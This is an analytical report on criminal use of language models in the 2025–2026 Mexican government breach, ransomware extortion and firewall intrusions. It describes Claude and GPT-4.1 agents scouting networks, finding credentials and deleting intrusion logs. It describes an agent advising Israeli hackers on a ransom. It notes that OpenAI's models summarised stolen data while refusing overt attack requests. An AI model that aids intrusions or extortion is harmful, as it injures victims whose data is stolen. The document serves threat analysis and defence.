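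Summaries in a standard format shorten this work because the operator can compare servers on the same few items and ignore the unpromising ones. Simpson says the attacker got thousands of reports with ready-to-execute plans, including which internal system to attack next and which credentials to use. Trend Micro says an agent that reads program code, settings and activity records can find an exposed password almost immediately, a task that used to take a long manual review.

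Gambit's totals work out to about eight and a half reports per server, or roughly 50 a day if the attacker produced them evenly over seven weeks. One person could skim 50 short reports a day but would struggle to study them all. Some may therefore have gone unread, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how much they helped the attacker.

Nobody appears to have measured how much human reading the reports replaced. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) quotes Eyal Sela of Gambit, whose estimate is hours instead of days or weeks. Dragos gives the same estimate for how much Claude sped up the development of attack tools. Both estimates are experts' impressions, and neither company timed a person doing the same work.

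The reading also did not require the best model available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and had stronger models by December. An attacker could probably have used an open-weight model for this part of the work.

### Who was in charge

Gambit's 75% figure is a share of commands, so it is clearer than Anthropic's claim that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign. But commands vary in size as much as tasks do, and an agent that checks its progress after every step will issue many more commands than a person doing the same job, which increases the agent's share.

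Security companies disagree about the models' role. Check Point calls AI "the operational core of the attack" and rejects the idea that it was just a productivity tool. Trend Micro found that the attacker used the agent mainly as an assistant, supervising it and interrupting to correct it when it went in the wrong direction.

Trend Micro's description fits the published numbers better. Paganini reports more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code, which is at least 20 a day over seven weeks. The Star reports that Claude executed thousands of commands, so each prompt probably led to only a few commands on average. Claude entered most of the commands, but a person gave it instructions throughout.

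### Conflicting figures

Published accounts differ on the number of victims. The Star names eight government bodies: the tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and the Monterrey utility. Later accounts of Gambit's April report, such as Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican*, give nine.

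| Account | Government bodies | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | 6 | 27 December to 4 January |
| The Star, February | 8 named | about a month from December |
| Paganini, March | 10, plus a financial institution | from December |
| Hackread, on the April report | 9 | December to February |

Trend Micro's lower number covers only the first nine days, so it does not contradict the others. The difference between the counts of nine and ten is harder to explain, but Gambit may have dropped or merged a victim while reviewing the material. Nine is the better figure because it comes from the later and more detailed report.

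The number of attackers is also uncertain, which matters because the claim that a model let one person do the work of many depends on there being only one attacker. Hackread, SOCRadar and Check Point follow Gambit in describing one operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. Trend Micro leaves open whether it was an individual or a group. Chat records alone can't show how many people were involved, since several people can share an account.

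The meaning of the best-known figure, 195 million, has changed as other outlets repeated it. The Star refers to documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, Expert Insights to citizen records, and Live Science to identities. But Mexico had only 132.3 million inhabitants in 2024, according to its federal audit office, the Auditoría Superior de la Federación. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) reports that the records cover entities as well as individuals, which explains part of the difference. Duplicates and people who have died may account for some of the rest.

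Thomson Reuters also reports 52 million directory entries at the tax authority, and Live Science reports 15.5 million vehicle records. Together with the taxpayer records, these add up to 262.5 million records, but the same person could appear in all three sets.

The figure of 195 million taxpayer records is safer as an estimate of how many the attacker could reach than of how many the attacker took. Most accounts put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes, and Paganini puts it at more. If 150 gigabytes included all 195 million records, each could take up no more than about 770 bytes, or a few lines of text, and only if the voter, health and civil registry data took up no space. The attacker may have compressed the files, but may also have been able to view the records without copying all of them. Thomson Reuters describes the records as exposed, and the lookup tools would have made a full copy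 less necessary.

### Denials from the agencies

The tax authority told Bloomberg it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had not identified any unauthorised access in recent months. The state of Jalisco also denied a breach and said only federal networks had been affected, although the tax authority and the electoral institute are both federal bodies and had denied being breached.

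An earlier version of the same story, Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), reports that the national digital agency would not comment on the breaches. Mexican officials said in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but it is unclear whether they meant this attack.

Clean access logs are weak evidence that no breach occurred, because the attacker had asked Claude to delete records of the intrusion, and a thief who logs in with an employee's real password can look like that employee. Mexican authorities have also issued at least one doubtful denial before. According to CloudSEK, a security company, the state of Oaxaca denied a theft of police data in 2024, and the hacker then defaced the state government's website as proof. CloudSEK also notes that affected institutions have disputed some hackers'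 claims, especially about the size of databases.

Gambit benefits from publicity about the breach. According to Claims Journal, it released the research when it launched publicly and announced that it had raised $61 million from investors. A breach of 195 million records attracts more attention to a new company than one of unknown size.

Findings from two other companies support Gambit's account of the intrusions. Trend Micro matched the attacker on the exposed server it examined to the one in Gambit's report, and found that some of the attacks on government bodies had ended in theft. Dragos concluded that the attacker had significantly compromised the Monterrey utility's office network, though it was working with Gambit on material Gambit had recovered. Neither company's findings confirm the volume of data or the number of records, for which Gambit remains the main source.

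### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This confirmed that its model had been misused, but not the size of the theft. OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts and thanked Gambit for contacting it. Neither company claimed to have noticed the attacker before Gambit did.

OpenAI also said that its tools had refused to comply with the attacker's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with Gambit's count of 2,597 reports from GPT-4.1. Dragos also found that OpenAI's models had processed the collected data and produced structured text in Spanish.

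OpenAI and Gambit may be describing different requests. A model can refuse to help break into a server but still summarise a list of its accounts and settings, because system administrators often ask for such summaries. If so, OpenAI counted the requests that its model recognised as attacks and missed the ones that looked like routine work. OpenAI made its statement in February, before Gambit published its full report, so it may not have been responding to the figure.

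### Where the passwords came from

Simpson said the reports specified which credentials the operator should use, which raises the question of how the models identified them. CovertSwarm, a company that tests its clients' defences by attacking them, considers it extremely unlikely that Claude found working passwords on the open internet by itself. It thinks the attacker more probably had them already, or that Claude made educated guesses that happened to work. It also suggests that Gambit's wording may have confused suggesting which passwords to try with obtaining them.

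Trend Micro's findings suggest that passwords also came from the victims' own servers. The agent looked for them in program settings and databases on machines the attacker already controlled, then tried them elsewhere in the network. The model helped by finding these passwords faster than a person would have.

How the attacker first got into each network remains unclear. Gambit found evidence that the attacker had exploited at least 20 software flaws, which would explain some of the break-ins without any stolen passwords. The attacker may also have bought working logins from infostealer logs, in which case the language models did not help with that step.

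CovertSwarm also asks whether anyone had tested the attack plans. A model can write thousands of confidently worded plans that would fail, and Claude had often overstated its findings in the espionage campaign. The confirmed intrusions show that some of the attacker's methods worked, but not how many of the 2,597 reports contained a workable plan. The attacker failed to get into Monterrey's industrial server, even though it had looked promising to Claude.

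### Fast models and old systems

People were breaking into Mexican institutions well before this attack. CloudSEK lists eleven attacks, leaks and disclosures from 2024 that it links to a group called Mexican Mafia. The targets included police, universities, courts and the state oil company, and CloudSEK does not mention language models in any of these cases. One of the hackers said that getting into Mexico City's court system took "10 to 15 minutes" because its old software lacked security updates. The hacker may have been boasting, but the group later published the courts' source code and the credentials of 162,439 users. CloudSEK notes that nobody has attributed Gambit's case to this group.

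Attackers evidently did not need Claude to take large amounts of data from Mexican institutions. A separate leak in January 2026, by a group called Chronus, came to 2.3 terabytes, about fifteen times the volume in Gambit's case. According to TV Azteca, the federal digital agency acknowledged that the thieves gained part of their access with valid usernames and passwords. Some of the systems were more than 20 years old, and private contractors ran others with poor maintenance and supervision.

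The attacker in Gambit's case also had trouble where the defences were better. Trend Micro studied this campaign alongside a similar one against Brazilian financial companies, and saw attacks fail because the agent could not get further into a well-secured network. Dragos found no new techniques in Monterrey. Claude had written the attacker's main toolkit, about 17,000 lines of code, using methods that were already public.

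These findings suggest that the attacker got in because the systems were weak, and worked so quickly largely because of the models. Mexican Mafia had several members, and its eleven incidents were spread over most of 2024. The attacker Gambit described, possibly working alone, compromised nine government bodies in about seven weeks. The comparison is rough, because CloudSEK's list mixes serious thefts with minor disclosures and the group may also have been busy with other activities. But it agrees with Dragos's finding that work that usually takes days or weeks took hours.

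The models probably made the most difference after the attacker had broken into the networks. One person with ordinary tools could have broken into several badly maintained agencies, but making sense of 305 servers while attacking other organisations would have been much harder. GPT-4.1 did much of that analysis. In this case, being able to read files with little effort led to more stolen data, but there is much less evidence that it helped the attacker make money from the data afterwards.

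The case may not be typical of how attackers use models, because outsiders learned of it only through the attacker's carelessness. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found similar carelessness in a later campaign in Mexico and Ecuador, where the attackers left a chat interface open to the internet. Those attackers also struggled to copy sensitive files. Attackers who secure their servers leave far less for researchers to find, so the known cases may make model-assisted attackers look less skilled than they are.

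Mexico has since adopted a national cybersecurity plan. Recorded Future's *Evaluating Mexico’s New Cybersecurity Plan* links the need for the plan to repeated incidents at federal, state and local institutions. It still ranks ransomware as the top threat to Mexican organisations. In December 2026, Periódico Zócalo's *México enfrenta récord de ciberataques y brecha tecnológica* reported that the government had been temporarily closing websites and blocking millions of attempted intrusions.

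## Ransomware groups that use models to read stolen files and set demands

There is little evidence that the attacker in Mexico made money from the stolen data. Extortion groups have more practice at contacting victims, negotiating a price and collecting payment, so a model that reads stolen files should be more useful to them. In 2026, investigators described several groups that had used models to read stolen files or had at least discussed it.

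### How FulcrumSec negotiates

The most detailed evidence is on FulcrumSec, a data extortion group that has been active since about September 2025 and doesn't encrypt its victims' data. According to GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026), FulcrumSec gets into companies' cloud storage with login credentials it has stolen or found exposed, then downloads whole databases. The report counts 21 organisations that the group claims as victims, while *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) says the group claims 25. Uren notes that FulcrumSec uses models to work out what it has stolen, and doesn't need AI to break in.

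GuidePoint Security works with ransomware victims and sees their negotiations. In one of them, FulcrumSec had stolen a complicated production database and explained to the victim, step by step, how to link each customer's records across several databases. GuidePoint concludes that a model had worked this out, because the explanation was more complex than it expected from the group. A person without inside knowledge would also have needed a long stretch of concentrated work, and the negotiations seemed too short for that.

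GuidePoint Security's inference is reasonable, but the company could not identify the model and cites no record of the group using one on this database. Two details in its own report also weaken the argument. In GuidePoint's re-creation of the message, FulcrumSec tells the victim that the design of the database made the linking "trivial". This may be a boast meant to embarrass the victim, but if it is true, a good database programmer could have done the work fairly quickly. GuidePoint also treats the message's clear English as a sign that the group used a model, yet says elsewhere that FulcrumSec sometimes uses British spelling and may include English speakers.

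Linking the stolen data made it more threatening, whoever did it. FulcrumSec said it could connect a customer's name to a bank account, income and full loan history. It also had notes "about the most difficult moments of their lives" for hundreds of thousands of customers. Ordinary database software can join the tables once somebody understands how they fit together. Picking out the most damaging notes would be a better use of a language model, but the message doesn't show that the group had done this.

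FulcrumSec based its demand on the stolen files, whereas other extortionists commonly base theirs on the victim's revenue, which they look up on a business information site such as ZoomInfo. GuidePoint Security found that relying on the files left FulcrumSec with little reason to back down. A victim can dispute a revenue estimate, which is often wrong, more easily than an accurate description of its own database.

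DragonForce, which has sold its affiliates analysis of stolen data since August 2025, tells victims that it has lawyers on staff. In the same report, GuidePoint Security calls this almost certainly false and says that the "lawyer" is a language model, though it doesn't publish its evidence. If GuidePoint is right, DragonForce uses the model to write plausible-sounding legal threats, which may be enough to frighten a small company that has no lawyer to check them.

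### A $25 million demand

In June 2026, FulcrumSec contacted the breach news site DataBreaches.net about the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Uren reports that FulcrumSec claimed to have 1.3 terabytes of data in 700,717 files, including private AI models for drug discovery and material on five undisclosed drug programmes. FulcrumSec said it had used a team of AI agents to analyse the models. It believed the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of work, and it first demanded $25 million.

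All of this comes from FulcrumSec itself. The group probably used some software to go through the files, because a person spending ten seconds on each of the 700,717 files would need about 1,950 hours, or roughly a working year. But FulcrumSec claimed only that agents had analysed the company's AI models, not that they had read every file.

The estimate of three to five years is also doubtful. An agent can easily produce such a figure, but checking it takes expertise in drug development, and Novo Nordisk has far more of that than an extortion group. Even a correct figure would not show how much the data could sell for. A legitimate competitor could not openly build a drug programme on stolen research, so FulcrumSec may have had few buyers to threaten Novo Nordisk with. Uren does not report the outcome.

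FulcrumSec also uses models to write for people other than its victims. After stealing data from Avnet, a technology company, in October 2025, it sent a report to vx-underground, an account on X that follows cybercrime. The report listed every file, explained what the files contained and described the thinking behind the group's logo. Uren quotes vx-underground as saying that FulcrumSec had done "every bit of research and write up for me". The group claimed that it had used an OpenAI access key stolen from Avnet to produce the summaries with ChatGPT, which would mean that Avnet was billed for them.

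Few journalists or lawyers would search a terabyte of leaked documents for a story or a lawsuit. A finished report on the documents saves them that work and makes the threat of publication more serious. Uren suspects that FulcrumSec had class-action lawyers in mind when it called Novo Nordisk's security "absolutely catastrophic".

### Half a million files from an Israeli company

The fullest account of a model advising an extortionist during a negotiation comes from a November 2026 case. Israel's Channel 12 broke the story, based on work by Gambit Security, the company that found the Mexican conversations. Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) reports that Russian hackers stole about half a million files from a major Israeli company, including financial reports, bank details and personal information about its executives.

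The hackers asked an AI agent to assess the company's finances and estimate how much they could demand. The agent concluded that the company could afford about $500,000 and helped draft a demand for that amount. A company representative replied that a manager would never approve anything close to it and that experts put the typical cost of such an attack at $60,000 to $80,000, but said the company was willing to negotiate.

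The hackers gave this reply to the agent, which interpreted it as a sign that the company was open to a deal. The agent advised the hackers to present the ransom as "insurance" against damage from a leak rather than a penalty.

Most of this advice was obvious. The representative had said outright that the company would negotiate, and the company's financial reports would have shown roughly what it could pay, as in the GTG-2002 case. The agent may have helped more with finding those reports among half a million files, and with language, since many of the files were presumably in Hebrew. In the Enron study, models handled unfamiliar languages much better than standard search tools did.

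NEWSru.co.il's *Российский хакер поручил ИИ взломать сеть израильской компании и вести торг* (2026), a report from a Russian-language Israeli news site, describes a single hacker rather than a group. It says Gambit considers this one of the first cases it has found in which AI helped prepare and conduct the ransom negotiations as well as break in and analyse the data. Neither the company's name nor the outcome is public, so it is unknown whether the AI's advice earned the hacker anything.

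The public has only a short summary of the case, and neither news report explains how Gambit saw the exchanges with the agent. If Gambit found exposed conversations, as it did in Mexico, it has better evidence of what the model did than GuidePoint Security has in the FulcrumSec case.

### What The Gentlemen discussed and what they did

The Gentlemen are a Russian-speaking ransomware group that appeared in mid-2025. They claimed 277 victims in the second quarter of 2026, six fewer than Qilin, the most active group. In May 2026 somebody leaked part of their internal chats. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) counts 3,366 messages, written between November 2025 and late April 2026. Members had less reason to exaggerate in these chats than in public, where they write for victims and customers.

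One member, Protagor, proposed renting graphics processors and having Qwen 3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, process hundreds of gigabytes of data stolen from victims, according to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026). Protagor mainly wanted to find control panels and further ways into victims' networks. This is closer to how the attacker in Mexico used models than to a search for embarrassing secrets.

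Investigators disagree about whether the group acted on the plan. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) concludes that it appears to have remained theoretical, and quotes Protagor admitting, "I have no idea how to do that, but I think it's possible." Ransom-ISAC's timeline, however, lists "GPU rented for data analysis" for April 2026.

The timeline may report a suggestion as something that happened, since KELA also describes only a proposal. Somebody may also have rented the hardware and got no further. Sophos' profile *GOLD SHERWOOD* (the security company's own name for The Gentlemen) says it is unclear exactly how the affiliates used AI. On this evidence, the group had probably not managed to read stolen files in bulk with a model by the end of April 2026.

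The group did use models for other work. The administrator, zeta88, built a control panel in three days with AI help, but warned colleagues that they still had to understand and correct the code. Members also used models to look up answers to technical questions. One message quoted by Ransom-ISAC recommends GPT and Claude for playing a negotiator. A model can polish a negotiator's messages without seeing the stolen data, so the message isn't evidence that the group had solved the harder problem of reading that data.

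Later discoveries show that affiliates use models heavily. In October 2026, SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) described servers run by affiliates of The Gentlemen and of INC, another ransomware group. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that there were seven servers, which held stolen credentials and 46 builds of encryption software.

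The 8,257 messages are more than twice as many as the members wrote themselves in the leaked chats, though an agent can produce dozens while working on one task. SOCRadar calls the operation an "AI-driven intrusion ecosystem", which suggests that much of the work was breaking into networks. The number of messages doesn't show whether a model read a stolen contract or proposed a ransom.

Falcon Internet's *When the AI Ran the Hack* (2026) summarises a Gambit report about an attacker who used Claude Code to break into at least eight organisations from late June 2026. Gambit linked the attacker to The Gentlemen with medium confidence. By that summer, at least one probable affiliate had moved from talking about AI to relying on it during attacks, though the model's known role was again in the intrusion.

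The Gentlemen have also started to publish summaries of their attacks. Blackpoint Cyber's *The Gentlemen* (2026) reports that the summaries list the affected systems, estimate how much data the group stole and often include screenshots. They resemble FulcrumSec's reports to journalists. A model could easily write them, but so could the person who carried out the attack, who already knows most of what they contain.

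### Claims made to sell or to frighten

These groups' public claims are much weaker evidence. In November 2026, The Gentlemen demanded a ransom from the chip company Nvidia and started a countdown on their website. Naprys (2026), in *Nvidia ransom demand*, reports that the group had shown no proof of a breach when the countdown had 235 hours left.

The same caution applies to TITAN's claim of 700 gigabytes in under an hour, which is the criminals' own advertising. If a tenth of that was text, at about four characters per token, a model would have to read 17.5 billion tokens, or nearly five million every second. At $0.10 per million tokens, the lowest price OpenAI charged in 2026, this would cost about $1,750, which an extortionist could easily afford. The speed is harder to believe. Software could sort the files by name and type and pass only a few to a model, but then the model would not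 have read 700 gigabytes.

### What the same groups do without a model

The Gentlemen's chats include an example of people using stolen files by themselves. In April 2026, a British software consultancy announced a breach and said the intruders had reached only typical business data, such as contracts and contact details. In a draft ransom letter, zeta88 claimed to have much more, including clients' infrastructure data and login credentials, and pointed to possible violations of European data protection law.

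The group then used the consultancy's files against one of its clients, a company in Turkey. Check Point Research found that zeta88 searched the files for information about the client and used an internal document about a migration project. The Gentlemen planned to show the client how they had got in and encourage it to take legal action against the consultancy. This would put pressure on the client and punish the consultancy, which they called "a very bad company".

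The attackers eventually listed both companies on their leak site and credited the consultancy as their "access broker". This was misleading at best, because they had first entered the Turkish network through a vulnerable VPN device. The listings also suggest that the plan didn't work, since almost all groups offer to keep a victim's name off their site, or remove it, in return for payment, according to GuidePoint Security.

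Check Point Research does not mention a model in this operation, and the attackers hardly needed one. They knew the client's name, so an ordinary search would have found the relevant documents. A model might help more when attackers have the files but don't know which company to look for. The Gentlemen have claimed more than 400 victims, and many of those victims' archives must contain files about customers and suppliers, too many for any member to remember. A model could go through the archives and suggest which companies to attack next, which is close to what Protagor had in mind.

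Setting a price didn't require much reading either. Ransom-ISAC found that The Gentlemen looked up revenue on ZoomInfo and opened negotiations from something like a price list:

| What the victim would buy | Opening price |
|---|---|
| Decryption of its files | $65,000 to $80,000 |
| Removal of the stolen data | $95,000 to $120,000 |
| A report on its security | $25,000 |
| All of these | $100,000 to $225,000 |

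The highest package price is the sum of the highest individual prices. The administrator also wrote a follow-up letter about fines and lost reputation that the group could adapt to any company. The Gentlemen became one of the two most active ransomware groups in the world with these simple methods.

Some extortionists had already gone further by hand. Forescout, a security company, describes an earlier leak of ransom negotiations in which one attacker allegedly based high demands on the victims' cyber insurance. An insurance policy can show how much money is available for a ransom, and a thief can find one by searching the stolen files for the word "insurance". Both of that attacker's cases were still unresolved when the negotiations leaked, and neither victim had yet paid.

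### Does better reading bring in more money?

Reading the stolen files should help an extortionist, because many victims don't know at first what was stolen. In the leak Forescout studied, a Czech municipality told its attacker that the stolen data was not critical. An attacker who has read the files can reply with a list of the critical ones.

But a detailed account of the theft also helps the victim. Synnovis needed more than a year to work out whose data the thieves had taken, and FulcrumSec gives its victims some of that information for free. A company that knows whom to notify can do so sooner, and then has less to gain from paying. Publicity also weakens FulcrumSec's position. After the group told a news site about the Novo Nordisk breach, the company could no longer pay to keep the breach secret, only to keep the files unpublished.

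At least one of FulcrumSec's negotiations failed. Dataminr, which sells alerts about security threats, reports that the group allegedly stole about 300 gigabytes of data from youX, an Australian lending platform, in February 2026. The data covered more than 444,000 borrowers. After the talks broke down, FulcrumSec republished samples along with what it said were internal emails and court summonses. Someone had evidently picked out material that would embarrass the company, but this did not lead to a deal.

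| Victim | Evidence that a model analysed the data | First demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company (FulcrumSec) | GuidePoint Security's inference | not public | not public |
| Novo Nordisk | FulcrumSec's own claim | $25 million | not public |
| Israeli company | Gambit, through the press | $500,000 | not public |
| Unnamed company (The Gentlemen) | none | $250,000 | paid about $190,000 |

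The only known payment in the table went to a group that had probably not yet used a model to read stolen files in bulk. Victims who pay usually keep quiet, so the first three entries may include one who paid, and the table doesn't show that models are useless for extortion. Uren says that both FulcrumSec and DragonForce have sometimes received payment, but nobody has published the amounts or compared them with what similar groups get without models. FulcrumSec's own record doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison either, because the group was apparently using ChatGPT on stolen files by October 2025, about a month after it began.

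GuidePoint Security, like Coveware, finds that victims are more willing to pay when they cannot recover their files any other way. Using a model to read stolen files does not stop victims from recovering them, which is a reason to expect only a modest effect on payments.

Uren sees ransomware groups responding in two ways to the falling share of victims who pay. INC and a related group, Lynx, use AI to attack more organisations, while FulcrumSec uses it to get more from each victim. Uren concludes that technically minded criminals use AI to hack and sophisticated ones use it to negotiate. The Gentlemen don't fit this division well, since members recommended models for negotiation and affiliates apparently used them for intrusions.

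### What a wrong estimate costs

An extortionist who asks for too much can usually lower the demand. In the case where The Gentlemen are known to have been paid, they first asked for $250,000 and settled for 24% less. If the agent in the Israeli case overestimated what the company could pay, the hackers may have had to do little more than send some extra messages.

An attacker who trusts the estimate and refuses to lower the demand can lose money. Suppose the Israeli company would have settled for the $60,000 to $80,000 its representative mentioned. Holding out for $500,000 would make sense only if the chance of getting it was better than 12% to 16%. An agent's confident estimate of what a company can afford might persuade an inexperienced criminal to take that gamble. Delay also hurts the attacker, because it gives the victim time to restore its systems and notify the people affected.

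The agent's estimate of what a company could afford may also have been a poor guide to what it would pay. KELA found that Wick, a member of The Gentlemen, told another member that a utility with revenue of $20 million can be a better target than a manufacturer with $200 million, if shutting down the utility would cause more trouble.

Asking for too little is a harder mistake to notice. If a company would have paid $400,000 and the model recommends $100,000, the company pays quickly and the attacker is pleased, even though the model's error cost the attacker $300,000.

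## How much skill attackers still need

Most of the attackers described so far were already experienced. The attacker in Mexico corrected Claude throughout, and the administrator of The Gentlemen warned colleagues that they had to understand and fix what a model wrote. Security companies have given two answers to the question of whether people without that experience can now do similar damage.

CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* quotes Amazon's chief security officer as saying that AI is "lowering the barrier to entry" and making some attacks "more accessible to less sophisticated actors". If so, more people will be able to do serious harm.

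Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes attackers who use AI to work faster, with "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware. On this view, models mostly save time for attackers who could have done the work without them.

Both views can be right about different attackers. One way to tell skilled attackers from beginners is to look at what they do when the model fails. A skilled attacker can find the mistake and try something else, while a beginner is stuck. Investigators could see this in a few cases because the attackers left their records on unprotected servers.

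### The Aurora affiliate

Aurora, also written Aur0ra, is a ransomware group that became active around April 2026. Gambit Security, which also found the Mexican conversations, found a server that the group had left open to the internet. The Reuters story *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack Seven Firms* (Satter, 2026) reports that Gambit reviewed 28 chat sessions from the server, dated 8 April to 21 May. In them, one or more hackers instructed an agent in Cursor, SpaceX's coding assistant. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more basic model than Anthropic's best.

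*Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes hackers who already had access to each network before they used Cursor's AI agent. They gave the agent a working login or an existing connection, then asked it to survey the network or gain further access. Most of its commands failed at first and needed several rounds of changes. Some tasks eventually succeeded, but others produced only a report of what the agent had tried.

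Gambit does not separate the hackers' corrections from the agent's own. Whoever made them, someone had to judge when to trust the agent. In one session the agent rated its own suggestion's chance of success as "VERY HIGH", but that rating means little because the agent's first attempts usually failed.

Gambit counted ten organisations in these sessions. Its director of threat intelligence, Eyal Sela, told Reuters that the agent "probably" made the hackers 30% to 50% faster, according to Ya Libnan's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals of Israeli startup used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool* (2026). Without the agent, they would have got through about seven or eight of the ten in the same six weeks if he meant that they worked at 1.3 to 1.5 times their usual pace, or five to seven if he meant that each task took 30% to 50% less time. Either way, at least half of the attacks would probably have happened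 anyway.

Sela's estimate is an impression, and Reuters could not establish how much the agent contributed to the break-ins. Sela estimated a much larger speed-up for the Mexican attacker, from days or weeks to hours. The two tasks differed, and the Aurora hackers may also have had less to gain.

CloudSEK (2026) examined an exposed directory and concluded that it belonged to a single Russian-speaking affiliate. The affiliate was clearly experienced, having built a private collection of hacking tools, rebuilt one public toolkit and followed the same routine in one network after another. Much of the other attack software was public code, copied unchanged. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* likens the sessions to "a junior intruder working a shift with a senior engineer on call". CloudSEK's evidence fits this comparison only if the agent is the junior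 intruder and the affiliate is the senior engineer.

The affiliate could also make money from an intrusion. CloudSEK found the record of a negotiation that ended in a settlement, and the wallet for the payment held 7 bitcoin, probably from several victims. CloudSEK and TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, identified two confirmed payments to Aurora and two more that appeared to come from other victims. CloudSEK does not link any of this money to an attack that used the agent. It describes the affiliate using the agent to plan intrusions, not to read stolen files.

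### Seven, ten or more than twenty victims

Accounts of the Aurora case give very different totals, mainly because they count different things.

| Who counted | Number | What the number covers | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | at least 7, of which it identified 6 | companies breached with the agent's help | 8 April to 21 May |
| Gambit | 10 | organisations against which the hackers used the agent | 8 April to 21 or 26 May |
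| CloudSEK | more than 20, with deep access at 17 | all the affiliate's victims, with or without the agent | April to July |

Reuters reviewed only portions of the chats and counted breaches, so a lower number than Gambit's is unsurprising. CloudSEK's number is higher because it covers a longer period and doesn't depend on the agent.

It is less clear whether Gambit's ten are among CloudSEK's twenty-odd, but they probably are. Both companies describe an exposed server, chats with Cursor and what appears to be the same home-made tool, and their dates overlap. A later version of the Reuters story, BNN Bloomberg's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026), also credits both companies with the findings. However, UVCyber, a security company, calls Gambit's ten "additional", which would bring the total above thirty.

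The timing doesn't fit, because CloudSEK places the active use of Cursor in the final weeks of the affiliate's records, which run to July, while Gambit's chats begin in early April. Two people may have worked for Aurora in similar ways, in which case some of the ten could be separate victims. If there was only one person, then by Gambit's count the agent took part in fewer than half of their known attacks.

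Gambit found eight more targets in six countries but links them to an Aurora operator with only medium confidence, so they are best left out of the total until there is better evidence.

Four of the victims CloudSEK identified have appeared on Aurora's leak site, so they probably did not pay. The others did not necessarily pay, because some may still have been negotiating and the affiliate may never have sent the rest a demand.

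### A ransomware seller and three teenagers

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report contains one of the clearest claims that a model gave someone an ability they lacked. A seller in Britain used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or fixed the difficult parts, such as the encryption, without Claude.

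That judgement is uncertain, because skilled programmers also ask models for things they could write themselves. Even if Anthropic is right about the seller, the buyers gained little. Europol puts the price of access to LockBit's newest version at about $500, so a criminal who couldn't program could already get working ransomware for a similar price.

In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 over a fraud against Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese phone company. According to the police, the boys bought stolen logins, used ChatGPT to help with a program that tried them on the company's system, and resold the phone lines they obtained. They reportedly earned about 7.5 million yen in cryptocurrency, roughly $50,000 at the time.

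This was credential stuffing, which criminals had automated long before ChatGPT. The boys could have looked for an existing program or asked a friend who could write one. ChatGPT may have made this step easier, but their ages don't show how much, since some teenagers program well. The fraud also required stolen logins, which the boys bought from other criminals.

### More than 600 firewalls

Amazon had better evidence for its view because it could read the attacker's working files. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker did not need to exploit a software flaw, because these firewalls had login pages that anyone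 could reach and weak passwords with no second login step.

In several organisations, the attacker then took over the system that manages staff accounts and copied all its credentials. The attacker also targeted backups, as ransomware groups often do before they encrypt anything, but Amazon reports no encryption or ransom.

Amazon rates the attacker's own skill as "low-to-medium". Although coverage described the attacker as "unsophisticated", this person could run standard hacking tools and automate routine jobs. Models from at least two companies planned the attacks and wrote much of the software. Amazon would normally have expected that much software to come from a well-funded team, but the code was crude and broke in unusual conditions.

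The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures against all but the easiest targets. When a network didn't match the model's plan, the attacker could not fix the attack or think of another approach, and moved on to a weaker target. In the notes on one organisation, the attacker conceded that its most important systems were "well-protected". The Aurora hackers, by contrast, kept revising commands that had failed.

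These failures are good evidence that the attacker had limited skill, because they happened even with help from models. In early 2026, the models let one low-skilled attacker reach many organisations, but they did not make up for the attacker's lack of expertise against organisations with sound defences.

The figure of 600 devices probably overstates how much the model helped. That is about 15 a day, and ordinary software can try common passwords on far more. Some of the devices also belonged to the same organisation, or to a company that manages equipment for others. The attacker's work after getting in is more impressive, because an intruder of low-to-medium skill would often get stuck at that stage. But Amazon could not observe the same person working without a model, and it sells security services, several of which it recommends in the same post.

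### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In September 2026, Google reported a faster attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, apparently motivated by money, who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. The agents collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours and solved technical problems without the operator's help. ITPro reports that bigger groups with more resources usually work at this scale and speed.

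The credentials belonged to third parties, so the organisation whose systems the attacker took over was not the only victim. Google's figure is the number of credentials stolen and does not show how many worked or what the attacker earned from them.

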